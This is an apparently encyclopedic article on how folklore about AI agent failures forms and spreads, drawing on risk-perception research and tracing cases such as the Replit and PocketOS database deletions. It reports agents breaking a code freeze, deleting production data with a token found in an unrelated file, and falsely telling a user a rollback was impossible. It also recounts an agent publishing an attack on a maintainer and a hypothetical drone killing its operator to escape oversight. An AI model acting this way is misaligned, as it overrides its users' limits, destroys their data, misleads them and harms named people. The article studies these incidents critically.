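# Practitioner folklore about AI agent failures: how it forms, spreads and goes wrong

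## What practitioner folklore about AI agents is

Practitioner folklore about AI agents consists of beliefs about agent failures that people who build and use agents pass to one another without systematic checking. These beliefs spread through stories, jokes, slogans and rules of thumb. An AI agent is a language model with tools and permission to take several steps, such as editing files or running commands, towards a goal. A belief can be folklore and still be true, because the word describes how people came to hold it.

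One familiar piece of folklore is the advice never to give an agent production credentials, the passwords or keys to the live systems that customers depend on. Bytebase's *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*, an article on a database vendor's blog, puts it as "Never hand the agent a production credential." The rule comes with a story about an agent from the company Replit that wiped the live database of the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin in July 2025. It also comes with an explanation, that the agent could delete the tables because it had access to a connection string (the address and password for the database) that allowed it. The rule also implies that such failures happen often enough to be worth guarding against.

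Each of these four parts can be right or wrong separately. Lemkin's data did vanish, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it by hand after the agent had told him a rollback would not work, so a story that stops at the deletion overstates the loss. The rule can also fail when the story and the explanation are sound. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and a commenter on Slashdot objected that the agent had found the key and that nobody had given it one. If so, PocketOS could have followed the rule exactly and still lost the database. It would then have needed a rule about where keys are left. A rule can also work when the explanation behind it is wrong, because an agent that cannot reach the database cannot delete it, whatever its owner believes about why agents delete things.

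Frequency is harder to check because people rarely state it. In the PocketOS thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News (jeremyccrane's *An AI agent deleted our production database. The agent's confession is below*), a commenter named maxbond argued that a language model can produce any sequence of tokens (the fragments of text it writes in), including one that destroys a production system, and that any failure without a strong engineering control against it "will happen eventually." This is fair reasoning about what is possible, but "eventually" fits almost any rate. If every session carries the same independent probability p of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in n sessions is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which climbs towards 1 as n grows for any p above zero. Over a thousand sessions, that chance is 63% if p is one in a thousand and 0.1% if p is one in a million. The argument holds in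 both cases, but they justify very different precautions.

### How an agent acts, and why its users have to guess

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a weblog about these tools, defines coding agents as systems in which a language model writes code that is then "compiled, executed, tested or otherwise exercised by tools in a loop." The model writes text that requests an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. An ordinary program runs the command and feeds the output back to the model as more text. The model then writes its next request, and the loop repeats until it writes that the job is finished. Willison notes that Claude Code, the terminal agent from the AI company Anthropic, does this on the user's own machine. Unless someone has restricted its access, it can reach whatever the user's account can reach, including saved passwords.

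Users restrain an agent partly through a context file, a text file of standing instructions that the agent reads at the start of work. The file is usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and nothing forces the model to follow it. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that the file arrives "as context, not as enforced configuration", and that any instruction that must hold belongs somewhere stronger, such as a permission rule. Users can also enforce limits with code. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes a small script that inspects every shell command before it runs and blocks destructive ones, regardless of what the model has written. Many agents also stop and ask for confirmation before risky steps, unless the user has turned on auto-approve.

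A log of commands shows what an agent did, but not why it chose one command over another. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (Perry and Ammari, 2026) uses three sources of opacity identified by the researcher Jenna Burrell: companies keep their systems secret, most users lack the technical training to understand them, and even their designers cannot fully explain machine-learning systems. All three apply to agents. Asking an agent for its reasons produces more text from the same model, written after the event, and that text may not describe what caused the action. When the founder of PocketOS published an agent's "confession", one commenter in jeremyccrane's thread called that word "cringe" because the agent is not alive.

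Folk theories are informal explanations of why a system behaves as it does, held by people who cannot inspect its workings. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) points out that "folk" refers to the kind of explanation and not to the speaker's sophistication; researchers hold folk theories too. Perry and Ammari collected folk theories from 16 drivers of partly automated cars. One driver explained that his car tried to stop at the crest of a hill because it could not see the road beyond. Another kept the autopilot off in crowded tourist areas because of what he believed the car could perceive. Such theories change behaviour whether or not they are correct, and research has mostly not examined whether they are. According to *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), it focuses mainly on what the theories reveal about users' perceptions.

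### Incident reports and the missing denominator

*The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) contains an example with all four parts. Christopher Meiklejohn builds a live-music app with the help of agents. On 2 April 2026 he told Claude Code that a concert was under way and that the app had failed to detect it. The agent edited the production database directly, despite a standing rule that every database change must go through a migration, a script kept with the code. His account is an incident report, which is one person's public description of one failure, whether in a post, a screenshot or an issue tracker entry. Meiklejohn's folk theory is that perceived urgency makes the agent favour quick, visible results over process. His rule is never to tell the agent that something is broken during a live event. He bases the theory on a series of similar episodes and on the agent's own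 statement, when he asked, that it had put urgency first. He does not compare these episodes with how often the agent broke the same rules on quiet days.

A failure mode is a way in which agents repeatedly go wrong, rather than a single incident. In a constraint violation, an agent breaks an explicit instruction or limit set by its user, as Meiklejohn's agent did. In a destructive operation, an agent deletes or overwrites data, code or infrastructure without authorisation, as in the PocketOS deletion. In an inaccurate self-report, an agent makes a false statement about what it did, such as claiming that a test passed when it never ran.

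Unlike most people who share such stories, Meiklejohn also kept a tally. By 3 April it listed 64 incidents, which the agent itself had to log, and 31 of them were labeled as shipping without testing. The post doesn't include how much the agent was used, so there is no base rate, meaning how often failures occur per unit of use, such as a session or an action. The tool would be nearly unusable if the 64 incidents occurred in a hundred sessions, but fairly good if they occurred in ten thousand.

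Even when a failure count comes with a denominator, it depends on how hard someone looks for failures. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi logged 118 failures in a personal repository that received 912 commits (saved sets of changes) over six weeks. Thirty-five of them were found on a single day, when two audits ran, and small mistakes corrected in conversation were never logged.

Public stories are also skewed by which failures people choose to report. The relative reporting rate is how many times more likely one kind of failure is to be reported publicly than another. Suppose, with invented figures, that users post about one deleted database in ten and one false "tests passed" in a thousand. The relative reporting rate of deletions is then 100, so if a reader sees equal numbers of the two online, false test reports are actually 100 times as common. The real figure is currently unknown, but some gap is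 likely. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five coding tools and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. The group stresses that such bugs tend to be silent, because the agents suppress errors and the app appears to work. None of the nine patterns is a deleted database, though losing the data in a newly built test app would matter little.

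### Folklore and its neighbours

In *Folklore in Software Engineering*, Enoiu, Malm and Gay (2026) start from the folklorist Alan Dundes's view that any group with something in common, such as an occupation, has its own traditions. They define folklore broadly, to include narratives, heuristics and artifacts that circulate informally and shape a group's identity and values. They drew 15 items from earlier literature, including the legend of the programmer who is ten times as productive as colleagues, and interviewed 12 practitioners in Sweden, one of whom had seen project managers multiply a developer's estimate by pi. Practitioner folklore about AI agents is narrower than their definition and includes only beliefs about hazards.

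Much of what experts know about agents never becomes folklore because it is tacit knowledge, meaning skill learned through practice that they cannot fully put into words. An example is a feel for when a session has gone astray and is better abandoned. Folklore starts when somebody puts a lesson into a form that others can repeat, often without conveying when it applies.

A rumour is a claim about a particular matter whose truth is not yet settled. Some early readers of the PocketOS story wondered whether the company existed, which a little searching could settle. Folklore is harder to correct than a rumour because people would still believe the general lesson about agents and production databases if any one story behind it proved false.

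Formal guidance means standards, official advice and published security lists. It may contain the same sentence as a forum post, but an identifiable body has issued it and is accountable for it. Publication on an official website does not by itself make a text formal guidance. For example, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, consists of an AI-generated summary under a notice that the information does not represent the OECD's official views.

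### Where it travels and what gets lost

Issue trackers, the public lists where users report faults to a program's developers, have room for the most detail, including the version, the commands, the log and sometimes a developer's reply. Most people read them only when they need to.

On X, the first-person account does better. In a post that someone copied to another forum as *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the PocketOS founder names the coding tool, the model, the infrastructure provider and the time the deletion took (nine seconds), and blames "systemic failures across two heavily-marketed vendors". By contrast, alexeyondata takes the blame in the title *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, although an agent ran the command that wiped the data. The choice of culprit is part of the explanation from the first telling. Companies make this choice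 too. Fortune (2026) reported that after a series of outages, Amazon said only one had involved AI and blamed that one on user error, while internal documents had originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend.

Hacker News adds argument among commenters, who supplied much of the general explanation and the rules in the PocketOS thread. That thread had 219 comments after four hours and 407 after six. Objections also stay visible there, next to the claims they answer. Reddit threads often begin with a question to the crowd. In one thread gathered by *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the poster asks users of coding agents "where does trust break in your workflow?" That question draws many experiences at once, mostly from people for whom something did break, and short replies leave little room to describe the setup behind each one.

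Newsletters shorten the incidents they report. *AI Agent Deleted Production DB* covers the deletion in a few lines. The founder had described a confession that listed the safety rules the agent had violated, but the newsletter describes a log of "exactly why it thought that was the right call". It also tells readers whose agents can write or delete that they are "one ambiguous prompt away from this headline". The shorter version changes the explanation and implies that such failures are more common.

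Context files lose the most information about where their advice came from. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted notes on X about coding with agents. He complained, among other things, that models make wrong assumptions and "just run along with them without checking". A Hacker News thread on the notes, *A few random notes from Claude coding quite a bit* (bigwheels, 2026), drew 847 comments. Multica's *Karpathy-Inspired Claude Code Guidelines* turned the complaints into four principles in a single CLAUDE.md file, which anyone can add to a project with a short command. By July 2026 the guidelines had 188,000 stars, or bookmarks, on the code-hosting site GitHub. The command downloads the file but not the web page that quotes Karpathy. That page lists signs that the guidelines are working but reports no test of whether they do.

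Copying of this kind is common. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) examined rule files for Cursor, another coding tool, and found that 28.7% of the lines were exact duplicates, some of them from shared template collections. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) followed 247,694 instructions across 1,867 repositories and found that only 0.9% recorded why somebody had added them. Chakrabarti argues that maintainers hesitate to delete a rule when they no longer know what it was for, and the files more than triple in length over their lifetime. Some rules may guard against mistakes that newer models no longer make. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi removed one written rule and replayed the old failure on a newer model, the failure did not recur, though three runs are weak evidence.

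Context files record folklore, but they also contain many routine instructions that did not begin as a response to a failure. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), 78% of 99 surveyed practitioners said that they change rules mainly to correct the AI's errors, typically by adding a prohibition. Yet the same study's repository data show that most changes add or enrich background about the project. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found that the most common subjects of rules were code conventions, building and workflow.

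People with products to sell post in all these channels. *Most AI agent failures are actually workflow failures* (2026), a post on the founders' forum Indie Hackers, makes a frequency claim in its title but supports it with conversations rather than counts. In the replies, the poster recommends their own product for governing agents. A blogger quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) cautions that plenty of people who share their views online "have a financial interest in one product over another". Such an interest doesn't make the poster wrong about workflows or Bytebase wrong about credentials.

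### What is worth asking about it

For agent safety, the first question is how accurate the folklore is: whether the events happened as told, whether the explanations are correct, whether the rules work, and whether the failures people talk about are the most common ones. The second is how much it influences practitioners, and especially whether a story changes what they do sooner than formal guidance does. Safety researchers could also use the folklore as an early warning, or try to correct it where it misleads, but it is not obvious how to do either well.

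Few studies address folklore about agents directly. Enoiu and colleagues found little direct investigation of how beliefs pass between software practitioners, and AI comes up in their interviews mostly in sayings such as "AI will solve everything". *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) described human studies of agentic coding as "emerging but sparse". Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2022) come close to the subject in *It would work for me too*. They interviewed 17 developers and found that developers make sense of AI tools through the experiences other people share in online communities, but those tools suggested code and left users to run it. This section therefore relies on related evidence, including older research on rumour and risk, collections of public posts, session logs, context files and tests of popular claims. Nearly all of the recent material concerns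 coding agents. Agents that handle refunds or book travel may fail in other ways, and the people who see those failures may not post on forums such as Hacker News.

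## What research on rumour, risk and shared stories predicts

Most research on rumour and risk predates AI agents, and much of it concerns tornadoes, toxic waste and urban legends. It is still relevant because the people in those studies, like a practitioner reading about a deleted database, had to judge a hazard they had rarely or never encountered, using what they remembered and what others told them.

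### Judging frequency from memory

People who cannot count how often something happens tend to judge by how easily examples come to mind. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) named this shortcut the availability heuristic and explored it in ten studies. In one, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. It is easier to think of words that start with K than of words with K in third place.

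In another study, which is closer to reading about incidents, Tversky and Kahneman played recorded lists of 39 names, in which 19 famous people were all of one sex and 20 less famous people were all of the other. Of the 99 listeners asked which sex had more names, 80 wrongly chose the one with the famous names. The error came from memory alone, because the listeners had heard the complete list, whereas someone who reads about agents on a forum sees only an incomplete list of incidents.

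The same mechanism can produce false explanations. Tversky and Kahneman use it to explain experiments by Loren and Jean Chapman, who showed untrained judges psychological test material and diagnoses for hypothetical patients. The judges greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients drew peculiar eyes, and this kind of error persisted even when the true relation was negative. The judges thus "discovered" much of the unvalidated lore then common among clinicians. Folk theories of agents could go wrong in the same way. If two developers independently conclude that urgency makes an agent careless, they may both have noticed a real pattern, or the link may seem natural to them because they have watched people under pressure.

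The heuristic usually works, though. Tversky and Kahneman call availability a valid clue to frequency, since common events are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads when something other than frequency, such as fame, makes an example easy to recall.

### Deaths in the records and deaths in the news

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, tested such judgments against official statistics. They gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, pairs drawn from 41 causes of death and asked which killed more Americans, and by what factor. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. On average, the students thought accidents were 25 times as deadly as strokes. They also judged tornadoes deadlier than asthma, which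 killed about 20 times as many people. Still, participants could generally identify the more common cause when it was at least twice as frequent.

Part of the error was that people generally overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. This might happen even if what people read is unbiased. A developer who saw a representative sample of agent failures could still overrate a one-in-a-million deletion and underrate a daily nuisance. People also overestimated particular causes, such as floods and homicide, and underestimated others, such as diabetes, beyond what this general pattern would explain. Warning participants about these biases did not improve their estimates.

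To test their suspicion about news coverage, Lichtenstein and colleagues counted the deaths reported in a local daily newspaper on 184 days. They found 278 deaths from homicide and 29 from suicide. Nationally, suicide was more common, with 12,000 deaths a year per 100 million people against 9,200 for homicide. Relative to these national rates, the newspaper reported homicide deaths about 12.5 times as often as suicides. Diabetes killed more people than either, but the count included no deaths from it.

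Many later writers combined these findings into one claim, that the media exaggerate dramatic deaths and the public therefore does too. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested the two parts of this claim separately. A search of 816 articles found two later datasets, from Germany and Switzerland, that measured both media coverage and people's estimates for the same causes of death. Media coverage over-represented dramatic causes in all three countries, but only participants in the original American study overestimated them. The combined data from all three countries were about seven times as likely if people judged dramatic and undramatic causes alike as if they did not. The number of cases people knew of in their own social circles best predicted their estimates.

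Pachur's analysis relies on group averages and rankings, so it could miss distortions in individual judgments. Causes of death are also an imperfect comparison for agent failures, because nearly everyone knows people who have died, while a developer new to agents may know nobody who has lost a database to one. Still, the result suggests that experienced users may have a fairly sound idea of what goes wrong even if public stories about agent failures are badly distorted. Newcomers probably depend more on the stories.

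### Which stories people repeat

On a forum, readers do much of the story selection that editors do at a newspaper. In *Emotional Selection in Memes*, Heath, Bell and Sternberg (2001) used urban legends, which people tell as true, to study what makes people willing to repeat a story. They focused on disgust, partly because it is the least obvious reason to repeat one.

In the first study, 63 students rated 112 legends. Students were more willing to pass on a legend if it was plausible, interesting or surprising, or if its characters seemed real. They were also more willing to pass on disgusting legends, once the researchers controlled for the other factors. They were less willing to pass on legends with rich plots. Neither practical information nor a moral lesson made a detectable difference.

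In the second study, another 42 students read 12 legends in mild, medium or strong versions. In one legend, a man finds a dead rat in his soda. In the mild version he smells it before drinking, and in the strong version he swallows pieces of it. On a seven-point scale, students rated their willingness to pass on the strong versions 0.71 points higher than for the mild ones, although they found the strong versions less plausible. They were not clearly more willing to pass on the medium versions than the mild ones.

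People may not do what they say they would, so Heath and colleagues also counted how many of ten urban-legend websites had published each of 76 legends. Each additional disgusting element, such as contact with rats, raised a legend's chance of appearing on another site by about 20%. The websites' owners may have had unusual tastes, however.

A deleted database may alarm, anger or amuse people, depending on whose it was, but it doesn't disgust them. Heath and colleagues expected fear and anger to work in the same way as disgust, and gave historical examples, but their experiments did not test this. Eriksson and Coultas, in *Corpses, maggots, poodles and rats*, later treated choosing to hear a story, remembering it and choosing to pass it on as separate stages. Online, these might correspond to opening a thread, recalling it a month later and reposting it, and a story could do well at one stage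 and badly at another. Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn (2015), in *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex*, compared legends carrying social information with legends about survival and found no significant difference in which types 30 young adults chose to hear or pass on. The sample was small, but the result does not support the idea that a warning spreads simply because it might keep someone safe.

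### How a belief gathers followers

A story can spread widely without convincing its readers. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how doubters come to believe it through an availability cascade, in which hearing a belief voiced makes it seem more plausible to people, who then voice it too. A striking event usually starts the process.

In their example, Ames says that an abandoned waste dump is dangerous, and four other people come to agree without examining it. Barr has serious doubts but accepts the claim because Ames seems to believe it. Cotton would otherwise have called the idea silly, but he takes it seriously because two people now believe it. Douglas notices that all three seem alarmed and agrees without further thought. Entin learns that all his friends believe it and decides that they cannot all be wrong.

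A calculation with invented figures shows how little evidence may lie behind such agreement. Suppose the dump is harmless and each person receives a private hint that is right two times in three. Everyone starts undecided, hears the earlier verdicts and weighs them sensibly, following their own hint if there is a tie. If Ames and Barr both get the wrong hint, both say "dangerous". Cotton's hint points to "safe", but two hints outweigh one, so he says "dangerous" as well. Everyone after him is in the same position, so a thousand matching verdicts would still rest on only the first two hints. If the first two people disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. Each pair has a 1/9 chance of both being wrong and a 4/9 chance of both being right, so one group in five ends up agreeing on the wrong answer.

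Kuran and Sunstein call this the informational part of a cascade. It requires people who know little about the matter and who differ in how readily they follow others. If everyone responded to the same news at once, opinion would shift suddenly but not spread from person to person. The reputational part requires people who will adjust what they say to protect their standing. Someone who doubts that the dump is dangerous may stay quiet, or even join in, to avoid seeming stupid or callous. The next person hears only alarm and becomes sincerely alarmed. Kuran and Sunstein call people who set out to start cascades, for selfish or unselfish reasons, availability entrepreneurs. Examples would be a vendor that sells safety controls for agents and publicises every deleted database, or an engineer who publicises them out of worry.

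Cascades can stay within one community, so two groups may settle on opposite beliefs. Enthusiasts for agents could come to agree that only careless users lose data, while sceptics agree that every agent will eventually cause a disaster. In either group, if the agreement rests on little information, a small piece of contrary news may overturn it.

The theory is hard to test. Ames and Barr are imaginary, and Kuran and Sunstein support their argument mainly with histories of public scares, where other explanations are possible. A belief that spreads because many people have separately experienced the same failure looks much like a cascade. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know whether each new believer had experienced the failure or only read about it. The reputational part of the theory may also apply less well to programmers' forums, where many people enjoy disagreeing in public.

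### Evidence from people who use and build software

Research on computer security is closer to the folklore about agents. In *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, Wash (2010) interviewed home computer users and identified eight folk models, four about viruses and four about hackers. People used the models to decide which expert advice to follow and to justify ignoring the rest. For example, someone who believes that hackers pursue only important targets sees little reason to protect a home computer. Even clear advice may fail to persuade this person, because it is about a threat they don't believe in.

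In *Stories as Informal Lessons about Security*, Rader, Wash and Brooks (2012) asked where such ideas come from. Most people they surveyed had learned lessons from security stories told by family and friends. Many had also retold a story, so one incident could influence several people. Respondents said the stories affected how they thought and acted, but a survey cannot show how much their behaviour really changed.

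These were mostly people without technical training. Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird (2016), in *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering*, surveyed 564 developers at Microsoft and found that they held strong beliefs about what affects software quality. The developers based these beliefs mainly on personal experience rather than research, though professional programmers might be expected to rely more on evidence. Their beliefs varied from project to project and did not necessarily match the data from the project they were working on.

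Both this survey and Pachur's analysis stress experience close to home, but they differ on how well it serves people. Part of the reason may be that personal experience is a poor guide to how often rare events happen. Suppose an agent destroys data once in every 10,000 sessions. A developer who has run 500 sessions has about a 95% chance of never having seen this, and could reasonably conclude that the danger is imaginary. The few who have seen it would conclude that it is common.

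### The case for trusting shared stories

Stories can make up for this weakness. A thousand such developers would run 500,000 sessions and see about 50 cases of destroyed data. If even a few wrote about it, the others would learn of a hazard that most would never have discovered themselves. They would not learn how often it happens, but knowing that it can happen may be enough for a developer deciding whether to keep a backup.

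Daily users may also notice faults that a system's makers have missed. Perry and Ammari argue that drivers of partly automated cars have valuable knowledge of local conditions and unusual situations, but that manufacturers mostly collect data from the cars without asking the drivers. In their interviews, one driver described a car that swerved to avoid a deer but would drive straight through large boxes and potholes. Another had concluded that his car would avoid only things that looked like cones. An engineer could test either observation in an afternoon, even if the drivers are wrong about how the car recognises objects. But the interviews don't show whether any driver found a fault before the manufacturer did.

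Kuran and Sunstein, who theorise about mass error, accept that campaigns about a risk can draw attention to a long-neglected problem, and that a small community may be closer to the truth than the society around it. A cascade may also fail to sway people who have good information of their own. In Heath and colleagues' first study, plausibility helped a legend at least as much as disgust did. People who use agents every day are well placed to judge plausibility, at least for failures they can recognise.

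### Four predictions for agents

*People over-report dramatic failures.* Destructive operations, such as deletions, should make up a larger share of the failures in public posts than of those in session logs. This prediction has the best support, because the media over-represented dramatic deaths in all three datasets Pachur compared. It would be wrong if researchers sorted the failures in posts and logs into the same categories and found that deletions made up no larger a share in the posts. They would have to count incidents rather than posts, because people can post about the same deleted database on several forums. Over-reporting would not prove that practitioners worry too much about deletions, because one deletion can do more damage than hundreds of small mistakes.

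*People under-report dull failures.* Examples are a false claim that a test passed, or an unnecessary change that somebody later has to undo. This prediction needs its own evidence, even if the previous one is right. If deletions are over-represented in posts, something else must be under-represented, but it could be another dramatic failure, such as a leaked password that a company prefers to keep quiet. Dull failures might go unreported because nobody finds them worth a post or because nobody notices them. Logs can help identify failures that people noticed but didn't post about, but they may not settle how many went unnoticed, since whoever reads the logs can miss a silent error too. The prediction would be wrong if dull failures made up the same share of public reports as of carefully checked sessions. It could also be right for X but wrong for issue trackers, where people go to report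 small faults.

*Explanations favour intention over mundane causes.* People can be expected to say that an agent panicked, lied or ignored them more often than they mention an ambiguous instruction or an overly broad permission. The evidence for this prediction is thinner. Perry and Ammari's drivers described their cars in human terms. One thought that too many pedestrians and vehicles overloaded the car's senses, and another thought that his car could not keep going on empty roads in Montana because it had too little to take in. But these explanations concern perception, not motives. Stubbersfield, Flynn and Tehrani (2017) include a bias towards social information among five biases that help stories spread, which might favour stories about an agent's motives over stories about a faulty setting. Programmers, however, have professional reasons to look for the setting. It would count against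 the prediction if public accounts of incidents named mundane causes as often as technical investigations of the same incidents did. A human-sounding explanation could also be useful. If experiments showed that urgent wording reliably makes an agent skip steps, "it panicked" would help people predict the agent's behaviour, even if nothing in the agent resembles panic.

*Retellings drift towards a simpler moral.* As people retell an incident, they are likely to drop the software version, the permissions and the recovery of the data, and keep a short lesson such as "never trust an agent with production". Stubbersfield and colleagues cite a growing body of research showing that information becomes easier to transmit as it passes between people. The students who disliked rich plots also fit this pattern. Yet a moral did not make legends more popular with those students, and some rumours grow.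 Heath and colleagues recount that during the Detroit race riots of 1943, a rumour that a white woman had been raped grew to include her murder and then a baby thrown into the river. Such additions make a story more infuriating, but not simpler. People online can also copy a post word for word or link to the original, which was impossible with spoken rumours. Tracing incidents through successive versions would test the prediction. It would be wrong if late versions kept the technical details as often as early ones, or if the lesson gained conditions and exceptions.

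## Individual stories traced from first post to common lesson

A story about an agent can contain up to four claims that need separate checks: that the event happened, that the stated mechanism is right, that the right person or system is blamed, and that the loss was permanent. The stories below are well known, and most have sources that readers can trace. They are useful for finding where in the retelling an incident gets distorted, though they are a poor sample for estimating how often this happens.

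### A drone simulation that nobody ran

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone. He said it earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator made the final decision on each strike. When the operator refused permission, the drone killed the operator, who was keeping it from earning points. After its trainers penalised killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give it orders. The society published the story in its summary of the conference, and within days news outlets reported it as a test that the Air Force had carried out.

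An Air Force spokesperson denied that any such simulation had taken place. On 2 June the society added a note to its summary in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke". He said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military and the Air Force had never run it.

The event did not happen, and even in the first version nobody was hurt, because the operator was simulated too. The mechanism has better support, since researchers have documented many simulated systems that raised their score in ways their designers did not want, though none with a plot like this. Hamilton still thought the outcome plausible. That is a reason to run a test, but people who repeated the story treated the outcome as a test result. The drone was also not a language model with tools, so the story belongs to the wider folklore about AI, and people have borrowed it to talk about agents.

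### Replit's deleted and recovered database

Jason Lemkin told the Replit story in posts on X as it happened, while he was experimenting with building an app by chatting with an agent. He had ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing without his permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. Customer and vendor therefore agree on the event, unlike in most stories of this kind.

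They are less helpful on the mechanism. Lemkin posted screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results, and many people repeated that word. The repairs Masad promised suggest a duller explanation. They included separating the development database from the live one; until then, the agent had been experimenting on the same data the app depended on. Lemkin also complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce a freeze, so his freeze was only a request in a chat window.

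The agent said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin posted that the rollback had worked, while Fortune described a recovery by hand, but in both accounts the data was recovered. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", though Lemkin had begun the project less than two weeks earlier. Both claims exaggerated the loss. The false claim about the rollback may have been more dangerous than the deletion, because a user who believed it would have stopped trying to recover the data.

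### PocketOS and its retellings

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, is careful at the outset to say who did what. He describes the agent as the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. He writes that it deleted the database and "all volume-level backups" in one API call (a request from one program to another) to Railway, the company that hosted the data. A volume is roughly a rented disk.

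Short news items added details. VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that the agent was working on a task in staging, a test copy of the live system, when it hit a credential mismatch. It found a Railway token, a password for programs, in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* adds that the volume held both the live data and the recent backups, and that PocketOS had not realised the token allowed such access. The Verge advised readers to treat the details with caution because some came from the chatbot.

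Later versions depart from this in ways that are easy to check. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor. In fact, Cursor was Anysphere's product and Anthropic supplied the model, a distinction Crane had already made in the opening lines. The error matters for assigning blame because a model may choose a bad action, but the company that builds the tool around it decides which actions need a human's approval. Treating the two companies as one hides that second decision.

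In a September retelling, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) goes further, writing that the agent found "an AWS key", deleted the database, and then "went looking for the backups and deleted those too". In the original, the token was for Railway, not AWS (Amazon's cloud service). The agent also didn't look for the backups. They were on the same volume as the data, so one call deleted both. Smith's version suggests a persistent intruder, whereas the original points to a storage arrangement in which anyone who deleted that volume would have deleted the backups too.

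Smith based the article on an interview with Archit Lohokare, chief executive of the security vendor AppViewX, and argued that the company's product would have flagged the AWS key or stopped the deletion before it reached AWS. But the PocketOS incident didn't involve an AWS key. The product may handle Railway tokens equally well, but the article gives no reason to think so.

Two other versions change how the agent got access. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, PocketOS allowed the agent to operate with production-level access. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* likewise says the developer gave the model access to the live environment. These versions are partly right, because PocketOS had created the token and left it where the agent could read it. But Crane complained that nobody knew what the token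 could do, and neither version mentions the token.

The foundation also says the agent deleted "production code". Prada (2026) does the same in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, recalling in October that an agent had wiped out a person's entire company by deleting the code that ran it. Crane lost data, not code. Programmers usually have several copies of their code, on their own machines and on a hosting site, but there may be only one current copy of a customer's booking.

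Responsibility is shared, and each party has stressed someone else's part. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. In remarks carried by the press, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, described the agent as a customer's rogue AI with a fully permissioned token. He also conceded that the agent had called an old part of the API that lacked Railway's usual delay on deletions. PocketOS was also partly responsible because its newest backup outside the volume was about three months old. Mallett quotes Crane and the agent, but nobody from Cursor, Anthropic or Railway.

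Mallett reported that the company recovered its data two days later, and The Verge also reported that it was "eventually recovered". ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) credits Cooper with helping to restore data within an hour of joining the discussion on X, but predicts that a full reconstruction will take weeks. Crane's post, which ChatAI puts at 4.5 million views, explains the mechanism better than the other accounts, but it is among the least reliable on the outcome because he wrote it the day after the deletion, before the recovery. Mallett reports the recovery but still quotes Crane's statement that three months of reservations "are gone" without noting that it was out of date.

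### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small change meant to make the code faster. Shambaugh closed the submission because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers and required a person to answer for AI-written contributions. The agent then published a blog post that named him, accused him of gatekeeping and attributed his decision to prejudice and insecurity. It later posted an apology.

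The first-hand record is unusually good in this case. The submission and the replies to it are public, the agent's posts were public, and Shambaugh wrote his own account within days. These sources show that the attack happened and that it followed the rejection, so nobody has to rely on a screenshot.

How much of it was the agent's doing remains uncertain. Shambaugh did not know at first who ran the agent. An anonymous operator later came forward, described the project as a social experiment, and denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication. But the operator had an obvious interest in denying involvement, and there is no complete public log of the operator's messages to the agent. The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality, which included encouragement to hold strong opinions and not back down. Such instructions can explain an aggressive post without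 any resentment on the agent's part. Whether or not the operator ordered the attack, they had set up an agent that could publish about named people without review.

Unlike the other stories, this one was retold with fabricated quotations. The technology site Ars Technica published an article that attributed AI-generated quotations to Shambaugh, who had never said or written them. The site retracted the article and apologised. For a short time, the established outlet's version was less accurate than the blogs'.

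No data was lost in this case. Permanence here means that copies and discussions of the original accusation remained after the agent apologized. But most people who know of the accusation probably learned of it from Shambaugh's account, as an example of an agent behaving badly.

### The 48,000 files

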